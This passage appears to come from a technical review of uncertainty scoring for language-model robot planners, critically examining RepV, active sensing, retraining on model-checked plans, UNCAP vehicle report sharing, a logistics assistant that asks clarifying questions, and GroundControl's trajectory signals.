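Yang and colleagues trained RepV on 400 programs and 15 English rules. The rules paraphrased five logical formulas, so NuSMV could supply the correct verdict for each program. A standard text encoder turns the program and the explanation into 1,536 numbers, and a small network compresses these to ten. Training groups the cases the interpreter judged correctly into one cluster and those it misjudged into another. If a new case falls on the misjudged side, RepV reverses the interpreter's answer.

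The paper calls a plan "safe" when the interpreter and the model checker give the same result on whether it obeys the rules. Even a plan to drive into a crowd is "safe" if the interpreter correctly classifies it as breaking the rules, so "correctly classified" would be a clearer name.

To attach a probability to its verdict, RepV measures the distance *d* from the new case to the nearer cluster's centre and compares it with another 400 labelled cases. If the nearer cluster is the correctly judged one, Bayes' rule gives

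P(correctly judged) = 1 − P(within *d* | misjudged) × P(misjudged) / P(within *d*).

Suppose the interpreter misjudged 80 of the 400 cases, or 20%. Four of those 80, or 5%, lie within the distance *d*, as do 156 correctly judged cases, making 160 in total, or 40% of all cases. The result is 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.975, which is the proportion of the 160 nearby cases that were judged correctly. The 20% is the base rate, and FMDP has no equivalent of it.

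The formula needs the distances of the misjudged cases, but at one point Yang and colleagues describe building the distance distribution from correctly judged cases alone. If their software does this, it repeats FMDP's omission. The estimate can also depend on very few cases. If eight of the 160 nearby cases were misjudged instead of four, it would drop to 0.95.

The score can also be too high because the formula averages over every case closer to the centre than the new one, which lies at the edge of that group. Suppose all four misjudged cases are among the 20 of those 160 cases farthest from the centre. Only 80% of the cases at that distance are judged correctly, but the new case still gets 0.975.

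The paper's worked example may have this problem. The interpreter classified a program for crossing a junction as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The case was 1.10 from the centre of the misjudged cluster and 1.25 from the centre of the correctly judged one, so it was close to midway between them. RepV still gave a 97.1% probability that the interpreter was wrong. NuSMV confirmed that the program complied, but one correct result can't show whether 97.1% was the right probability.

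Yang and colleagues tested RepV on driving in the Carla simulator, a wheeled robot outdoors, a four-legged robot indoors and a drone. For each, they checked 40 plans against five rules. RepV's verdicts were right at least 95% of the time for the simulator and the wheeled robot, which shared commands and tasks, and at least 90% of the time for the legged robot and the drone, which were not part of its training. It beat two simpler methods by up to 15%. One prompted GPT-4.1-nano directly for a verdict. RepV's own interpreter is o1-mini, so using that model would have made the comparison fairer. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the clusters.

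RepV also separates perception from decision more than FMDP does. Its programs call `pedestrian_observed()` while the robot is moving, and a model checker can test what the program does whichever answer the call returns. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the program is still correct, and the fault is clearly in perception. Yang and colleagues leave rules that depend on images, such as obeying a speed-limit sign, to future work.

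They also used RepV to train the planner. In one version, they kept only plans with an estimated probability of compliance of at least 0.8. This left 150 training examples, compared with 400 when they kept everything, and training levelled off after 175 steps instead of 1,000. In another version, the planner wrote two plans for each task and learned to prefer the one with the higher estimated probability, which took 120 steps. On 160 test plans across the four settings, both versions produced rule-abiding plans 10% to 20% more often than the competing methods, which either kept every plan or filtered plans by the interpreter's softmax confidence. The gains were largest on the legged robot and the drone. Yang and colleagues didn't compare RepV with training on plans that NuSMV itself had approved, which would be the obvious alternative when the formulas have already been written.

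## Acting on the scores: looking again, asking, withholding and retraining

Bhatt and colleagues act on the scores in three ways. When the perception score is low, the robot takes another picture. When the decision score is low, it doesn't carry out the plan. Before the robot goes into service, they retrain the language generator on plans that passed the model checker. They tested these remedies on 50 real driving scenes from their own ground robot and from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives.

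### Looking again

Bhatt and colleagues call the first remedy active sensing. The robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits a moment, then takes a new picture, repeating this until the perception score exceeds 0.7. With LLaVA-1.5-7B before retraining, this raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936 and the average decision score from 0.279 to 0.306.

Part of the rise in the perception score comes from the robot rejecting every picture that scores below 0.7, which raises the average even if the new pictures are no clearer than the old ones. The decision score is better evidence because the robot doesn't select pictures by it, but it rose by less than three percentage points. Bhatt and colleagues also didn't measure how often the original model's plans obeyed the rules without active sensing, so we can't tell from the road tests whether looking again led to better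 plans.

A stricter threshold makes the robot look again more often. In the Carla simulator, with the retrained model, Bhatt and colleagues set the perception and decision thresholds to the same value and varied it. At 0.5, the robot took 0.29 extra looks on average, and its plans obeyed the rules with a probability of 0.857. At 0.7 these figures were 1.18 and 0.959, and at 0.9 they were 3.65 and 0.981. Raising the thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7 thus improved the probability by about ten percentage points with about one more look, while raising them from 0.7 to 0.9 improved it by only about two points with about two and a half more. Because both thresholds moved together, some of the improvement may have come from withholding doubtful plans. The test also looks small, since the three averages match totals of 5, 20 and 62 extra looks across 17 scenes.

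Looking again also gives the robot more chances to accept a wrong reading. Suppose that at each look the model has a 10% chance of misreading a pedestrian in shadow with a score above 0.7, a 20% chance of reading the pedestrian correctly with a score above 0.7, and a 70% chance of scoring too low to pass. After one look, the chance of accepting a mistake is 10%. If the looks are independent and the robot keeps looking until a picture passes, that chance rises to 10/(10 + 20), or one in three. A better angle would improve these odds, but a second picture from the same spot might not.

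Bhatt and colleagues describe no limit on the number of looks, but one would help. With a threshold of 0.9, the weaker bound that still holds for the perception score allows about a 10% chance of accepting a misread object at each look. Over three looks, that chance could add up to 30%, which is what the bound allows for a single look with a threshold of 0.7.

The robot can also have a second model check the image it already has. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Guided Enhancement on Driving Perception System via Foundation Models*, used conformal prediction to turn an ordinary driving classifier's confidence into a similar score. They sent an image to a large, costly model only when that score was below a threshold. This improved accuracy by 10% to 15% and halved the number of queries to the large model. The second model can help when the classifier is weak, but not when the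 camera has failed to capture something, such as a pedestrian.

### Retraining on checked plans

Bhatt and colleagues used 800 Carla images to retrain the generator. They skipped any image with a low perception score, used the model to generate a plan for each remaining image, and kept the plans that obeyed all ten rules. They then trained the model to produce these plans from the same images and instructions.

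The image filter is meant to exclude plans that pass the checker only because the model failed to detect something, such as a pedestrian in shadow. Training on those plans would teach the model to ignore pedestrians who are hard to see.

On the 50 real scenes, the original model's plans obeyed the rules with an average probability of 0.316. Retraining on plans that had passed the checker raised this to 0.933, and adding the image filter raised it to 0.959. All three versions used active sensing. Retraining on checked plans therefore added about 62 percentage points, and the filter added 2.6. If each model wrote one plan per scene, the filter's gain is little more than one plan in 50 and could easily be luck.

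The abstract reports a 5% higher success rate and up to 40% less variability, both for the filtered version compared with the unfiltered one. The benefit of the whole method is much larger than 5%. In the final results, the filtered version leads by only 2.6 points, so the 5% is presumably the widest gap at any stage of training. The standard deviation fell from 0.048 to 0.025, or 48%, which is more than the abstract's 40%. In their conference slides, Bhatt and colleagues instead link the 40% to "a single re-query". Re-querying can't explain the difference between the two retrained models, since both could take new pictures.

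The unfiltered version comes from the group's earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), in which Llama2-7B, a text-only model, wrote several answers to each driving task. A program turned each answer into a controller, and a model checker counted how many rules the controller obeyed in a simple model of its surroundings, such as a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow. The group then trained the language model on pairs of answers to prefer the one whose controller obeyed more rules. If no formal model of the surroundings was available, the method could run the controllers in a simulator and count the runs that complied.

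That training raised the share of rules satisfied from 60% to 90%. The 90% isn't comparable with the 0.933 above, which comes from a measure in which breaking one rule makes a controller a failure. For the later comparison, Bhatt and colleagues also replaced the ranking with a simpler procedure that kept only plans obeying every rule.

In one of their examples, the instruction is to turn right at the stop sign, but the picture shows a red light, pedestrians crossing and no stop sign. The original model's plan was to pay attention to the stop sign and turn right. The model retrained without the filter detected that the sign was missing, but its plan was to move forward. The model retrained with the filter planned to wait for the green light and then turn right. This is clearly the best of the three plans, but it still doesn't mention the pedestrians, so it is safe only if they have finished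 crossing when the light changes.

### Withholding doubtful plans

Even the best retrained model broke a rule in four of the 50 scenes. All four plans had decision scores below the threshold of 0.7, so a robot that withheld plans scoring below 0.7 would not have carried them out. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as reducing violations from 8% to 0%.

Zero violations in so few plans doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If the robot carried out the other 46 plans, a system that fails on 6% of plans would still complete them all without a failure about once in 17 attempts. Bhatt and colleagues also don't report how many good plans the robot withheld, which matters because a robot that refused every plan would also have no violations.

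However, the averages suggest that the robot withheld few plans. The retrained model's average decision score was 0.955. If that average covers the same 50 plans, at most seven could have scored below 0.7, because eight would lower the average too much even if all the others scored 1. In that case, the robot withheld at most three good plans along with the four bad ones. Seven plans picked at random would include all four bad ones only about once in 6,600 tries. This is the best evidence in the paper that the decision score can be used to separate good plans from bad ones.

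The assumption about the average may be wrong, though. Four violations in 50 plans give a compliance rate of 0.92, but the paper reports 0.959 for the same model and scenes. The reported averages may cover several plans per scene, in which case the limit of seven wouldn't hold.

Withholding plans is practical only after retraining. The original model's average decision score was 0.306, so at most 44% of its plans could have reached 0.7, and the robot would have refused more than half. Bhatt and colleagues don't say what a robot should do after it refuses a plan, and stopping in the middle of a junction can also be dangerous.

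They also tried the method outside driving, calibrating it on 622 images of objects on a table. They show a robot completing one task there, dropping a block into a bowl without breaking a rule, but report no success rate.

### Asking other vehicles

When something blocks one vehicle's view, another vehicle nearby may have a clear one. *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025) lets self-driving cars send each other short text reports of what they see, with a confidence score for each object. In the paper's main example, a car is about to merge onto a highway, and a car approaching from behind can see traffic that the merging car can't.

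Every car first broadcasts its position and velocity. The merging car then requests reports only from cars that are within 50 metres and satisfy

(goal − other car's position) · (other car's velocity) > 0,

where the goal is the place the merging car wants to reach. The product is positive when the other car is moving towards the goal, so the test rules out a car that has already passed the merging area. It also rules out a stationary car, whose velocity is zero, even if that car is waiting at the junction with a perfect view.

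If two cars report the same object, the merging car keeps the report with the higher confidence. Bhatt and colleagues measure the benefit as information gain:

information gain = log(confidence with the report / confidence without it).

In their tests, communication raised average perception confidence from 0.25 to 0.71, a gain of log(0.71/0.25) = 1.04. They apply the same formula to the plan, using the probability that the language model gives its chosen plan with and without the report. That probability rose from 0.43 to 0.78, a gain of 0.60. The car ignores reports that don't raise this probability.

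Taking the higher confidence works badly when the more confident car is wrong. Suppose the merging car correctly labels an object "pedestrian" with confidence 0.60, and a car farther away labels it "signpost" with confidence 0.90. The merging car would adopt the wrong label. Information gain wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the higher of the two confidences is never below the merging car's own, so the gain for perception is never negative. More cars make the problem worse, since the highest of many confidences is more likely to be one that is too high.

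Bhatt and colleagues tested the system in four simulated scenarios with GPT-4o as the planner. The driving score combines progress, rule compliance and comfort.

| Method | Driving score | Route completed | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 48.9% | 39.7% | none |
| All cars send reports, no fusion | 52.4% | 79.6% | 89 KB |
| All cars send reports, with fusion | 78.8% | 87.2% | 89 KB |
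| Full system | 80.3% | 89.2% | 33 KB |
| Full system with camera images added | 69.5% | 88.3% | 33,600 KB |

Fusion, the step that combines the reports, accounts for 26 points of the driving score. Choosing which cars to ask adds only 1.5 points, but it cuts data traffic by 63%. Sending images as well made the driving worse, perhaps because the planner confused views from different cars. Over a larger set of nine scenarios, the full system averaged a driving score of 84.2%.

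No version combined the reports while ignoring the confidences, so we can't tell how much the confidences contribute. Some of the 26 points may come from giving the planner one consistent list of objects. The comparison with no communication may also overstate the benefit of communication. The sample prompt for merging forbids the car to merge if it has no descriptions of other cars. This could leave a car without reports waiting, and could help explain why it completed only 39.7% of its route.

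An answer to that prompt also shows the weakness of the decision measure. The model had no descriptions of other cars, so it chose not to merge and gave this choice a probability of 0.993. The probability was high because the prompt dictated the choice, even though the model had no information about the road. UNCAP's measure uses this raw probability, without the model checker or the calibration plans behind the earlier decision score.

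The raw probability isn't always available either. When Bhatt and colleagues tried GPT-5 as the planner, they couldn't calculate the information gain because OpenAI's interface didn't provide token probabilities. The earlier decision score would have the same problem, since it needs the probability of the answer "Y".

The *UNCAP* paper defines the perception score, u_p, in two opposite ways. At one point it defines u_p as one minus the calibrated confidence, so a higher value means less certainty. Later it gives the formula from the 2024 paper, under which a higher value means more certainty. Anyone reusing the method should also check which definition their program uses, because mixing up the two would make it treat the least reliable report as the most reliable.

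Each decision takes about 1.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the language model. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 45 metres in that time. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use the model only for occasional choices such as whether to merge, and leave steering and braking to a faster controller.

### Asking the user

A new picture doesn't help when the instruction itself is unclear. In *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for planning air transport that asks the user a question when it is unsure what they want. It first sorts each request into one of three goals: look something up, change the database or make a plan. If it sorts a request wrongly, the planning software could find an excellent solution to the wrong problem.

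The assistant scores its choice of goal much as RepV does, by measuring how close a request lies to a cluster of labelled examples. If the score is too low, the assistant asks the user a question such as "Do you mean to minimize cost or time?" This lets it check that it has understood the request before any planning starts, whereas KnowNo asks about the next step.

Yang and colleagues ran a small test, using 400 labelled requests to build the clusters, 200 to calibrate the score, 100 to retrain GPT-4o-mini and 200 for testing. Accuracy was 0.73 for the original model and 0.96 after retraining with the new score. Retraining with ordinary softmax confidence, but still using the clusters, gave 0.92, so the new score's advantage over softmax is at most eight of the 200 test requests.

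Yang and colleagues define accuracy over the requests that score above the threshold, so requests the assistant passes back to the user don't count as mistakes. The larger models in the comparison had to classify requests without being able to ask the user, which may favour the assistant. The abstract's claim of nearly 50% lower latency is also relative to those larger models. The retrained assistant was slightly slower than the original GPT-4o-mini, taking 1.33 seconds per request instead of 1.20.

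They also used the score to rewrite unclear requests. One request, which said that a blocking condition on the route between airports 1 and 5 "needs to be shown", scored 0.607. The rewritten version, which told the system to mark the route as unavailable in the database, scored 0.722. The new wording is clearer, but the user might have wanted to see the blockage rather than change the database. The system could settle this by asking the user, but not by comparing scores.

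A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure needs its confidence to be reasonable. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) studied robots that use a vision-language model to choose among actions. They warn that existing systems often assume these models are well calibrated, and that overconfident judgements can make the robot perform worse.

### Watching the whole journey

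The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends separating uncertainty about what an agent perceives from uncertainty about what it decides. But a robot can also go wrong gradually, by turning back and forth or getting stuck, even if each decision looks reasonable at the time.

*GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested which signals best identify such failures. The researchers ran GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash on simulated tasks in which a robot had to get within one metre of a named object. Their own score compares the robot's distance from the goal at each step with the distance expected from steady progress. It also includes how far the robot got, how direct its path was and how often it reversed.

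To compare signals, the researchers sorted the episodes from most to least trusted and calculated the failure rate among the trusted ones at every possible cutoff. They then averaged these rates and subtracted the average for a perfect ordering, so 0 is the best possible result. For GPT-4o, the result was 0.00 for their score, 0.28 for a random ordering and 0.19 for entropy, which here measures how varied the robot's actions were. For GPT-5-mini, the result for entropy was 0.03, close to perfect.

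A method based on conformal prediction did worse than random for all three models, with 0.40 for GPT-4o. It predicts the robot's next distance from the goal by extending its recent movement, and treats large errors as uncertainty. A robot stuck against a wall is easy to predict, so the method would probably rate it as very certain, and conformal prediction can't correct a nonconformity score that measures the wrong thing. Because the perception score measures a different quantity, this result isn't evidence against it.

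The near-perfect result for GroundControl is also less impressive than it looks. Darabi and colleagues calculated the score after each episode had ended, and a quarter of its weight depends on how much closer the robot was to the goal at the end than at the start. Since success means finishing within a metre of the goal, the score partly measures success itself. Calculating it also requires the true distance to the goal, which a robot searching for an object usually doesn't know.

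The share of attempted moves that the simulator rejected is a more practical signal, because a robot can count its failed moves as it goes. This signal scored 0.19 for GPT-4o, about as good as entropy, and 0.08 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.21 for a random ordering.
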